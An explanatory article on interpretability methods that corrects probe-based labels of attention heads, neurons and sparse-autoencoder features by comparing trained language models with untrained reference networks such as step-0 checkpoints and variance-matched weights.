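# Correcting probe-based labels of model components, with untrained networks as the chance reference

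## What does it mean to label a component with a probe?

In interpretability research, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, a probe-based label is a claim that one part of a network performs a particular behaviour. Researchers test the part for the behaviour and label it if its score passes a threshold. Some parts pass without having learned the behaviour. To correct for this, researchers can run the same test on a network of the same design with random weights. They treat the share of its parts that get the label as the rate expected by chance, and subtract it from the trained network's share. The practice has no standard procedure or single founding paper, and draws on several lines of work, most of them on language models.

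### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Almost all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers called a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to the vector at every position and adds it to that vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

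Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head divides a total weight of 1, called its attention, among that position and the earlier ones, and copies information from each in proportion to its weight. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has 144 heads in 12 layers. The rest of the layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, each of which computes a single number from that position's vector. Researchers also train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Heads, neurons and features all count as components here because a researcher can label each one separately.

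Training starts from random weights and updates them in many small steps. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that developers save along the way. A step-0 checkpoint, saved before the first update, has the same architecture as the finished model, but its weights are still random. The best-known public set belongs to Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. According to the paper that introduced the family, *Pythia* (2023), the developers saved each model at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* lists 154 checkpoints and describes the first as "Initialization (before training)". Step-0 checkpoints also exist for OLMo 3 and for a training run of GPT-2 Small, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses both. Other developers'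 public checkpoints start later. Those of OLMo 1B begin after 2 billion tokens of training and those of OLMoE after 20 billion, as Xu notes in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026).

### Fixed scores and fitted probes

A probe is any test that scores a component for a behaviour or a property. Some probes are fixed scores, which need no training. The researcher writes a formula, runs text through the model and calculates the value. Others are fitted probes, small classifiers that the researcher trains to predict a property from a component's activations, which are the numbers it outputs.

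The previous-token score is about the simplest fixed score. If a(t, s) is a head's attention from position t to position s, the head's score on a sequence of T tokens is the average of a(2, 1), a(3, 2) and so on up to a(T, T−1). In a constructed example with the four tokens *the cat sat down*, a head that puts 0.9 of its attention from *cat* on *the*, 0.8 from *sat* on *cat* and 0.7 from *down* on *sat* has a previous-token score of 0.8.

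The prefix-matching score tests for induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) defines these heads by their behavior on sequences of the form A B … A. At the second A, an induction head attends to B, the token that followed the first A, and makes the model more likely to predict B next. The prefix-matching score is the average attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. The paper measures it on repeated sequences of random tokens, so that a head cannot score well by relying on word pairs that are common in ordinary text.

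The two scores usually appear together because the two behaviours depend on each other. A head compares the information at its own position with the information at earlier positions, but the token *c* alone contains no information that *b* came before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds it by copying each token's identity one position forward, and the induction head then finds the position marked "preceded by *b*".

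The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head also requires copying, which concerns the head's effect on the model's output, and they scored it separately. A researcher who labels heads by prefix matching alone has therefore tested only half of the definition.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) fed Pythia models sequences of words from different frequency bands, some common in the training data and some rare, and trained a linear probe to classify the band from the output of an MLP. The probe's best accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.68 across models. This accuracy is harder to interpret than an attention average, because the probe's own learning may account for part of it. The study also tested individual neurons with a fixed criterion, which was whether a neuron's average activity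 differed between bands by a standard statistical test at the 1 per cent level. Between 62 and 68 per cent of neurons met it.

### From score to label

A score is a matter of degree and a label is a yes or a no, so every labelling procedure needs a cut-off. Bayat Makou and colleagues spell theirs out in full. Their inputs are 21 tokens long, plus a special start token. Five random words open the sequence, a target word follows, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model should produce the target. For each head they take the attention from the last position only, average it over many inputs, and compute

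- previous-token attention, the weight on the position just before the last, with a threshold of 0.20;
- first-token attention, the weight on the start token, with a threshold of 0.30;
- induction attention, the weight on the earlier copy of the current token, with a threshold of 0.15;
- entropy, a measure in bits of how widely the attention is spread (3 bits corresponds to an even spread over eight positions).

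They then divide each of the three attention values by its own threshold. A head gets a role if its value for that role exceeds the threshold and the divided value is at least 1.5 times the next highest. If no role has that lead, the label depends on the head's entropy. A head with entropy of 3.0 bits or more is "diffuse". A head below 3.0 bits gets the role with the highest divided value if the original value exceeds its threshold, and is diffuse otherwise.

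Two constructed heads illustrate the rule. The first has previous-token attention of 0.50, first-token attention of 0.30 and induction attention of 0.03. Dividing each score by its chance reference gives 2.5, 1.0 and 0.2, so the head is a previous-token head by a clear margin. The second head's scores are 0.26, 0.33 and 0.03, which become 1.3, 1.1 and 0.2. Its previous-token score leads by too little, so with an entropy of 3.1 bits the head is labeled diffuse. With an entropy of 2.4 bits, it would be labeled a previous-token head, even though it pays more attention to the first token than to the previous one.

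The rule labeled these percentages of heads in five Pythia models. Each is a raw rate, meaning the share of a trained model's components that receive a label before any correction.

| Model | Heads | First-token | Diffuse | Previous-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 48 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 22.9 | 6.2 |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 56.9 | 25.7 | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410m | 384 | 62.8 | 28.9 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
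| Pythia-1b | 128 | 56.2 | 32.0 | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 384 | 67.2 | 26.6 | 4.4 | 1.8 |

"Induction" can refer to two different measurements. In the table's induction column, Bayat Makou and colleagues' statistic measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token, whereas the prefix-matching score measures attention to the token after that copy. The shares in the table come to about 27 induction heads among the 1,088 heads of the five models. When the same researchers measured attention to the token after the copy instead, 100 heads passed the 0.15 threshold, almost four times as many.

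The labels also depend on the thresholds and the input words. Halving or doubling the three thresholds changed between 7 and 35 per cent of the labels, and when the researchers drew new words for the inputs, 77 to 87 per cent of heads kept their label. The comparison based on the labels was more stable. Previous-token heads were over-represented in the part of the copying circuit that all word frequencies share at every threshold setting, though the result was statistically significant in only 20 of 25 combinations of model and setting.

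Other studies use different thresholds. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (*What Survives the Reset*, 2026) score heads on a sequence of 128 random tokens repeated once, and require a score of 0.3 for an induction head and 0.5 for a previous-token head. Xu divides the attention on the target position by the average attention on the other positions. A head needs a ratio above 30 to enter a class, and above 50 or 100 to count as part of the circuit for a behaviour. On Xu's 256-token sequences, a head that put about a tenth of its attention on the target and spread the rest evenly would pass the threshold of 30 but fall well short of Fittschen and colleagues' 0.3.

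The choice of input can decide a component's label, even when the formula and threshold stay the same. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 Small while varying how many tokens of the pattern had already repeated. One head scored about 0.7 from the start, while the other scored below 0.3 after one repeated token and above 0.7 after a longer repeat. A researcher who used a threshold of 0.3 and short repeats would not have labeled the second head an induction head.

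### What researchers do with the labels

The simplest use of these labels is to count the heads of each type. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) uses four attention measures on short children's stories to sort the 192 heads of a model with a compressed form of attention. It finds five induction heads, all in layer 12, and hypothesizes that compression pushes induction heads into a single layer. Two or three wrong labels would substantially change this evidence, since it consists of only five heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares counts between models. Among the 30 top-ranked heads, it finds five induction heads in a model of 124 million parameters, two in Pythia 160M and one in Pythia 410M. The paper attributes this fall to induction being spread over more heads, each with a weaker score, and does not conclude that the larger model has lost the ability.

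Researchers also use labels to argue that one head has several roles. In their study of GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the attention layers, listed the ten features that each head contributed to most, and read the lists by hand. In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten features looked closely related. The researchers counted the remaining heads as having several roles, and so inferred that about 90 per cent of the heads perform at least two different tasks. This estimate depends on the reader's judgement of which features are related, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some single-role heads. They also switched off each head in layer 10 in turn, and found that head 10.2 made the largest difference both to copying digits from earlier in the text and to completing web addresses. This test links both of the head's roles to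 the model's predictions, a link that can't be established from attention scores.

A more recent claim of the same kind concerns Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing what a head attends to across a broad sample of text. Earlier work had described one early-layer head as helping to track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. In the broader sample, the head also linked the two parts of a year, such as the *1* and *776* of 1776, and the pieces of long words that the tokeniser had split. The head's activations fell into separate clusters for the three behaviours, and Luger and colleagues are "fairly confident" that the roles are distinct. By contrast, their best guess is that a second head, which previous research had linked to answering multiple-choice questions, has a single,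 more general role of helping the model repeat relevant earlier content, with multiple choice as one instance.

Neither study assigned roles by testing heads against a series of thresholds. When researchers do count roles that way, errors accumulate with the number of tests. For example, if 20 independent tests each mislabelled 5 per cent of the heads that lack the behaviour being tested, about a quarter of the heads with no role would receive two or more labels and appear to have several roles.

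Researchers can also use labels to find when a role appears in training. They score every head at a series of checkpoints and note when the first ones cross the threshold. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, at the same time as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In Xu's three models of about a billion active parameters, induction and previous-token heads appear within the first 0.3 to 2.1 per cent of training. These dates describe the kind of head more than particular heads, since the set of induction heads at formation and the set at the end of training overlap by only about a third. Dating a role this way also assumes that the label was absent at the start, which researchers can check with a step-0 checkpoint.

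For some tests, checking an untrained network gives a reassuring result. Fittschen and colleagues report that a randomly initialised model scores about 0.006 on their random-token test, a fiftieth of the score required for an induction label. But this is a favourable case, because the test applies a strict threshold to one narrow attention pattern. The result doesn't indicate how often an untrained network would meet a criterion that two thirds of a trained model's neurons satisfy. The raw rate in the trained model doesn't show how many of these labels an untrained network would also have received.

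## Why do untrained components pass the tests?

A component with random weights has learned nothing, but some of its scores are still high enough for it to be given a label. This happens partly because of the attention pattern that random weights produce and partly because of how researchers assign labels. The input also contributes, because an untrained network preserves much of the information in the text it receives.

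### Evenly spread attention on short inputs

For each position up to and including the current one, an attention head multiplies a query vector from the current position by a key vector from that position to get a single number. The softmax function then turns these numbers into weights that sum to 1. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out the result for a model with random parameters. The queries and keys are unrelated, so their products are close to 0 on average, and softmax gives each of the t tokens available at position t a roughly equal weight of about 1/t. Rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding word order, does not change this on average. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, but random vectors have no preferred direction.

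A head that spreads its attention evenly therefore has a previous-token score above zero. On an input of T tokens, the score is

(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) ÷ (T − 1).

For eight tokens, the sum is 1.718, and dividing by 7 gives a score of 0.245. The score falls to 0.159 for 16 tokens and 0.059 for 64. As a hypothetical example, suppose a researcher labels every head that scores above 0.20 a previous-token head. Every evenly spread head would then get that label on inputs of up to 11 tokens.

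Bayat Makou and colleagues also use a threshold of 0.20, but they measure attention from the last of 22 positions, where a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the previous token only 0.045. Input length also explains the low score that Fittschen and colleagues report for a randomly initialised model. On 128 random tokens repeated once, a head with evenly spread attention gets a prefix-matching score of 0.0054, close to their figure of 0.006.

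Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, applied the same previous-token average to sentences from English stories, using nine random seeds for each of four Pythia sizes. Heads with selective previous-token attention appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Trott preferred the plain average to a ratio of previous-token attention to self-attention because the ratio requires an assumption about the right baseline. But the plain average also has a baseline, which varies with sentence length. A head that attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones scores 0.20 on an 11-token sentence and 0.06 on a 64-token one, while its ratio is about 1 on both. Trott's timing results were about the same under both measures, but the results on where in the network the heads form differed.

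Random attention can be uneven. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small models with 16 heads and varied the context size, the number of tokens a model can see at once. Models with contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens had fairly high prefix-matching scores that hardly changed during training. To test whether these scores were above chance, the researchers simulated random attention by drawing sets of weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that sum to 1. They set it so that every division of the attention was equally likely. The table compares the scores needed to count as above random at the 1 per cent level with the scores that even attention would give on the same repeated sequences.

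| Context size | Score under even attention | Score needed at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Aoyama and colleagues concluded that models with these three context sizes had not formed induction heads. The required scores are probably stricter than necessary for a real untrained transformer, whose attention stays closer to 1/t than most of the simulated patterns. Because the required score depends on the input length, a threshold means little without it. A score of 0.3, which Fittschen and colleagues require on 256 tokens, would not count as above random with a context of eight.

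Longer inputs reduce an even head's attention to any one token, but they do not remove every positional pattern. Chowdhury shows that when every layer attends evenly, the tokens' combined influence across layers is far from even. In a constructed example with four tokens and two attention layers, the last position in the second layer takes a quarter from each of the four positions. Each position already holds an even mixture of the tokens up to and including its own, so the first token is in all four mixtures. Its total share is ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.52, while the last token's is 0.06. With 64 tokens, the first token has 4.7 times an even share.

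In a full transformer, each layer adds its update to the existing vector, so the last token keeps a large influence too. Chowdhury found the resulting U-shaped pattern of influence in an untrained 24-layer model with the Qwen2 architecture. A test that traces influence through several layers could therefore show a preference for the first token in a network where no individual head has one.

### Many tests on each component

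A component that faces many tests can also get a label by luck. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* screens heads for six patterns, which are attention to

- the token after an earlier copy of the current token (induction);
- the previous token;
- an earlier copy of the current token;
- the first token;
- the current token itself;
- the tokens two to five places back.

The paper notes that using this screen alone would create a multiple-testing problem, so it first selects the heads whose output varies a lot with the input.

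A constructed calculation shows how large the problem can be. Suppose that a head performs none of six behaviours, that each test wrongly labels it 5 per cent of the time, and that the tests are independent. The probabilities are

- no label: 0.95⁶ = 0.735;
- exactly one label: 6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵ = 0.232;
- two or more labels: 1 − 0.735 − 0.232 = 0.033.

So 26.5 per cent of such heads get at least one label, and 3.3 per cent get two or more. In a model the size of GPT-2 Small, with 144 heads, about 38 would get a label, and about 5 of those would appear to have several roles, although none of them performs any of the behaviours.

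The average number of false labels is the same whether or not the tests are independent. Six tests at 5 per cent give 0.3 false labels per head, or 43 across 144 heads. Correlation between the scores affects how many heads share those labels. If all six scores rose and fell together, 5 per cent of heads would get all six labels and the rest would get none. Fewer heads would have a label than if the tests were independent, but more would appear to have several roles. If a head could pass only one test at a time, 30 per cent would get exactly one label. Real attention scores show both tendencies. A head's weights sum to 1, so more attention to the first token leaves less for the previous one. On short inputs, however, evenly spread attention raises all the scores together.

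The usual remedy is to make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For six tests, this lowers the threshold for each from 5 to 0.83 per cent, and the chance of at least one false label from 26.5 to 4.9 per cent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of positive findings that are false. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends it for exploratory work, where researchers can accept a few false findings to miss fewer real ones. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applied the procedure to tests on groups of neurons and noted that it assumes the tests are independent. This assumption is doubtful for heads in one network, because they process the same inputs and depend on the same earlier layers.

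### Rules that always assign a label

Some procedures give each component the label on which it scores highest. Without a minimum score, this rule labels every component in any network, trained or not. If there are six labels and the scores of each component in an untrained network differ only by noise, each label goes to about a sixth of the components, or 24 of 144 heads.

The false labels can also be concentrated in one behaviour. A head that attends evenly over 22 positions scores 0.045 on each measure. Dividing that score by Bayat Makou and colleagues' thresholds gives 0.23 for previous-token, 0.15 for first-token and 0.30 for induction attention. A hypothetical rule that chose the highest ratio would call every such head an induction head, because induction has the lowest threshold. The researchers' own rule avoids this mistake by classifying the head as diffuse, since its attention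 has an entropy of about 4.5 bits.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* also assigns each head its best-scoring pattern, but only if attention to the target is more than 30 times the baseline. A head that spreads its attention evenly has a ratio of about 1, so it gets no label. In trained models, however, the best-scoring pattern can hide other behaviours. At least 70 per cent of heads in Pythia 410M and the models of about a billion active parameters count as first-token heads, even though some may also have a weaker but still substantial induction score. To find heads with a specific behaviour, the paper therefore counts every head above that behaviour's threshold, even if it scores higher on another pattern. The strong first-token pattern develops during training, so a best-score rule can hide labels in a trained network that it would not hide in an untrained one. When this happens, the two networks'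 counts are not directly comparable.

### Information that was already in the input

Multiple testing cannot explain every high rate. If neurons responded no differently to common and rare words, about 1 per cent of them would pass Bayat Makou and colleagues' significance test, but 62 to 68 per cent did.

Random weights, like training, can make a neuron's average activation differ between two sets of words. In an untrained network, every word has its own random vector, so the two averages will almost never be exactly equal. A significance test can detect even a tiny difference if the sample is large enough, so more data would make an untrained neuron more likely to pass.

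This happens because random weights preserve the differences between inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely gives any two different prompts different final vectors. The argument runs as follows:

1. For a given pair of prompts, the squared distance between the two final vectors is a very smooth function of the weights (mathematicians call it real-analytic).
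2. A function of this kind is either zero for all weights, or zero only on a set of weights so thin that a random draw has probability 0 of landing in it.
3. It is not zero for all weights, because it is possible to construct weights that keep the two prompts apart. If the prompts differ early on, for example, a head can attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ.
4. Random weights therefore keep the two prompts apart with probability 1.

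The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. The researchers also show that training preserves the property, and they give an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from a layer's vectors at every position.

The theorem does not guarantee that a simple probe can recover the text, since two different vectors can be extremely close. But the design of a transformer makes the current token easy to identify. Each token starts as a random vector, which remains part of the sum because each layer only adds an update. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, two random vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04, so a linear classifier can separate the tokens well. Information about other tokens is also preserved, because a head with even attention outputs an average of what it copies from every token it can attend to.

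*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) is an early demonstration using LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Zhang and Bowman trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech from a network's internal vector for that word. Accuracy was 93.8 per cent with an untrained LSTM, about 3 points below the best trained network.

Most of that accuracy came from the word's identity. Giving each word its most frequent tag, without a network, scored 89.9 per cent, and the untrained word vectors alone scored about the same. The rest came from neighbouring words, which the random connections had mixed into the vector. Neighbouring words contributed more for supertags, a set of 1,327 detailed labels for a word's role in a sentence. On these, the most frequent tag scored 71.6 per cent and the untrained LSTM scored 85.4 per cent.

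A probe can also detect properties that a trained network does not need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another encoded linguistic properties that were unnecessary for the task. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In synthetic tests, probes predicted a property well above chance even when it was random noise in the training data. High accuracy means that a property can be decoded from the activations (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), but it does not show that the model uses the property.

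The amount of information that survives depends on the architecture. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine image-recognition networks. Where the output had enough dimensions to hold the variation in the input, reconstruction was almost perfect at any depth. Layers that compressed their input lost more. In seven of the networks, the recoverable share of the variance fell from about 1.0 in the first layer that combines neighbouring image positions to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. They also gave each layer random weights and attributed the difference in recoverability to learning. That difference varied between architectures, so no single chance level for a fitted probe applies to every network.

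### Fitted probes that memorise

A fitted probe can also add information of its own. In the simplest case, it memorises its training examples. A linear classifier with 768 inputs can generally fit any division of 769 examples into two classes, even a random one. Testing the probe on separate examples exposes this memorisation.

A subtler kind survives such a test. If the vectors identify the words, the probe itself can learn which tag goes with which word or combination of words, and apply this to new sentences that contain them. Zhang and Bowman suspected that their untrained networks did well for this reason, and varied the amount of training data for the probe. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The trained network is a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. Both network rows are for the first layer, and the untrained row shows the better of two networks.

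| Property and method | All the data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, trained network | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Part of speech, untrained network | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Part of speech, most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Supertag, trained network | 93.0 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| Supertag, untrained network | 85.4 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
| Supertag, most frequent tag | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

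When the probe was trained on 1 per cent of the data, the untrained network did worse than the most-frequent-tag rule on both tasks. The gap between the untrained and trained networks on parts of speech grew from 2.9 to 20.3 points. This would be expected if the probe relies on memorisation, because with few examples it has little chance to learn what each random vector stands for.

Zhang and Bowman then trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from each word's vector, choosing from about 1,000 words. The classifiers did better with vectors from untrained networks than with those from any trained network. The information needed for memorisation was therefore available, but the tagging probes may not have used it. The result also suggests that the trained networks encoded something about syntax beyond the identities of nearby words, since their vectors were worse for identifying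 those words but better for predicting tags. Later researchers measured memorisation more directly with control tasks, in which a probe has to learn arbitrary labels.

### Which causes respond to more data or stricter thresholds?

More data corrects false labels that come from sampling noise. In a constructed example, a head's true score is 0.14, its score varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.18, and the threshold is 0.20. If the average over 25 inputs is roughly normally distributed, it will exceed the threshold about 4.8 per cent of the time. With 100 inputs, this falls to 0.04 per cent. But an untrained head with even attention has a true score of 0.245 on eight-token inputs, and averaging over more of them won't bring that below the threshold. Longer inputs or a higher threshold would solve this problem.

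Stricter thresholds also deal with multiple testing, but they miss some components that do perform the function. In Pythia 1B, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found a full circuit of six heads. Three passed its usual induction threshold of 50 times the baseline, and the other three appeared only when the threshold was lowered to 30. Switching off the first three produced 94 per cent of the full effect on the model's ability to continue a repeated pattern.

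A rule that always assigns a label needs a minimum score or an option to assign none. More data will only make the rule's choice between labels more consistent. More training examples also help a probe memorise, so researchers can limit its training data or test it on words it has not seen. In an untrained network, the random vector for a new word has no connection to the vectors the probe has learned.

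Information that survives from the input is harder to deal with, because the probe detects something that is really there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar distinction between false findings that a correction for multiple comparisons can remove and harder cases, in which an effect is large compared with chance but unremarkable compared with a randomised network.

A stricter threshold can work only if the trained network scores higher than an untrained one and the researcher knows where to set the threshold. With all of Zhang and Bowman's data, a threshold of 95 per cent on parts of speech would separate the two networks, but both would pass a threshold of 90 per cent. The trained network's score of 96.7 per cent does not show which threshold to use, so a researcher has to run the same probe on an untrained network to choose one.

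## Which untrained network should serve as the reference?

The usual choice is the model's own step-0 checkpoint, which is the same network before training. Many released models have no such checkpoint, so researchers also build random networks. They can draw new weights from the original initialisation distribution, draw weights that match the trained ones in magnitude, or shuffle the trained weights. Each method keeps some properties of the trained model and destroys others, so the same probe can give a different reference rate on each network.

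### What each random network keeps

Developers initialise a model by drawing each weight at random, typically from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a small standard deviation. A fresh draw repeats this with a new random seed. It should give the same reference rate as the step-0 checkpoint, apart from sampling variation, because both come from the same distribution. But only the step-0 checkpoint shows where the trained model's own components started, so a researcher can use it to check whether a labelled head already had its label before training. A fresh draw doesn't allow this check, because its heads correspond to the trained heads only in their position in the architecture.

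To draw new random weights, a researcher also has to know how the original network was initialised. Developers may use different standard deviations for different kinds of weights, or scale them according to the number of layers, and a software library's default initialisation does not always follow the same rules.

Training changes both the arrangement of the weights and their size, and a comparison with step 0 mixes the two changes. A variance-matched network separates them by keeping the size of the trained weights but not their arrangement. To build one, the researcher replaces each weight matrix in the trained model with a matrix of the same shape, filled with random draws from a normal distribution that has the original matrix's mean and variance.

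The size of the weights determines how evenly a random head spreads its attention. The score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of their query and key vectors, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. If the entries are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s, the scores have a standard deviation of s². In a constructed example, s is 0.5 at step 0, so the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. A token whose score is one standard deviation above another's then gets e^0.25 = 1.28 times as much attention, so the step-0 head spreads its attention almost evenly. If training triples the size of the query and key weights, s is 1.5 in the variance-matched head and the standard deviation of the scores is 2.25. The ratio rises to e^2.25 = 9.5, so this head concentrates its attention on the tokens that happen to score highly under its random weights.

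This can move the reference rate in either direction. On eight-token inputs, a head that spreads its attention evenly has a previous-token score of 0.245. With a threshold of 0.20, nearly every step-0 head would get the label, but a variance-matched head that happened to favour other positions would not. With a threshold of 0.30, the step-0 heads would fail and some variance-matched heads would pass by chance. Averaging over many inputs removes a random preference for particular tokens but not for particular positions.

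A researcher can also keep the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and randomise the layers above them. Training gives related words similar embeddings, so a probe for place names might score well on this network even though its layers are random. With random embeddings, the vectors for *Paris* and *London* are no more alike than those for any other two tokens.

Shuffling the trained weights keeps their exact values, including unusually large ones that a normal distribution would rarely produce. Shuffling each row of a matrix separately destroys the learned arrangement, but applying the same reordering to every row only rearranges the columns. This leaves the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions) unchanged, and they are partly a product of training.

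Comparing a trained model with a shuffled version of it can show which properties probes detect only after training. One experiment did this with LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. The inputs were statements about the locations of cities. Half began with *Alice* and half with *Bob*, and half contained the word *not*. In the trained model, linear probes on the vector at the final full stop could detect *Alice*, *not*, and whether exactly one of the two was present, a property called an exclusive or (XOR). A probe that only detects whether at least one of the words is present gets the XOR right in three of the four cases, or 75 per cent of the time. In the shuffled model, probes still detected *Alice* and *not* but did no better than 75 per cent on the XOR, so random weights were enough for the two single-word properties but not for their combination.

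More specialised references match a random copy to the trained model's attention entropy, or replace only one head's matrices with random ones.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared several of these references on the same task. The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

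A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from one layer of a model and rebuilds it in two steps. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, z₁ to zₘ, and sets all but a few of them to zero. A decoder then multiplies each number by a direction, d₁ to dₘ, and adds up the results:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where b is a constant vector. Each entry in the list is a feature, with its own activation z and direction d. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that the sum comes as close to x as possible. In most of their experiments, Heap and colleagues kept the 32 largest activations for each token and made the list 64 times as long as x. For Pythia 6.9B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, this gives 262,144 features.

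A sparse autoencoder is more like a fitted probe than a fixed score because it learns from the language model's activations. Even when the model has random weights, the autoencoder can pick up regularities in the text from those activations.

The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
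- its step-0 checkpoint;
- a variance-matched network in which they redrew all the weights, including the embeddings;
- a variance-matched network that kept the trained embeddings and the trained output matrix;
- a noise control, which was the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurred.

The noise control keeps every trained layer but gives the same word a different vector each time it appears, so a feature has no consistent information about the text to respond to.

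For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and scored how well a language model could explain them. The procedure had three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, read the texts that activated the feature most strongly and wrote an explanation of what they had in common.
2. The same model read the explanation together with further examples in which some tokens were marked. In some examples the marked tokens had activated the feature, and in others they had not. The model judged which examples were marked correctly.
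3. The researchers summarised its judgements as an AUROC, the probability of ranking a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

In Pythia 6.9B, the results for the trained model and the three random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. If a researcher had called features interpretable when their explanation scores passed some threshold, the share of interpretable features would probably have been similar in the trained and random networks. The random networks did worse in Pythia 70M, and the gap with the trained model narrowed as model size increased. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks. On measures of how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, the random networks were also broadly closer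 to the trained model than to the noise control.

Training the autoencoders on ten times as much data gave similar results in the two models where the researchers tried it, as did using different dictionary sizes in Pythia 160M. But they repeated the measurements with five random seeds only for Pythia 70M. With a single seed and 100 features per autoencoder, the study could have missed modest differences in the larger models.

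The two variance-matched networks were closer to the trained model than the step-0 checkpoint was, most clearly in the larger models' L1 norm, which is the sum of the activations' absolute values. Heap and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the size of the weights. Training may change that size a great deal, and they redrew the weights in a way designed to preserve the trained size. If they are right, a researcher who compared the trained model only with step 0 would attribute some differences to learned structure even though random weights of the trained size can reproduce them.

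The trained and random networks did differ in the kind of features they produced. The researchers took the texts that activated a feature most strongly, added up its activation on each distinct token, and calculated the entropy of that distribution. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model, but in the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. For example, one step-0 feature in layer 12 of Pythia 6.9B responded to *trainers*, and another in layer 4 responded to *papers*. A trained feature in layer 8 responded to *Development* and *Authority* in phrases about economic development.

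Entropy alone does not identify learned features, since the noise control had high entropy throughout. In the random networks, however, features that responded to more tokens were generally harder to explain, and only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high explanation scores. A label that required both should therefore have a much lower reference rate than one based on the explanation score alone.

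Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why random networks scored so well. First, random layers may preserve sparse structure that is already in the input. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has different directions but the same sparse z. Second, random layers may create sparse structure themselves. In experiments with artificial data, the researchers passed both sparse and unstructured inputs through a small random network. The sparse inputs were much easier than the unstructured ones for autoencoders to represent with few features, but the difference was much smaller for the network's outputs. The researchers did not determine which explanation matters more in transformers.

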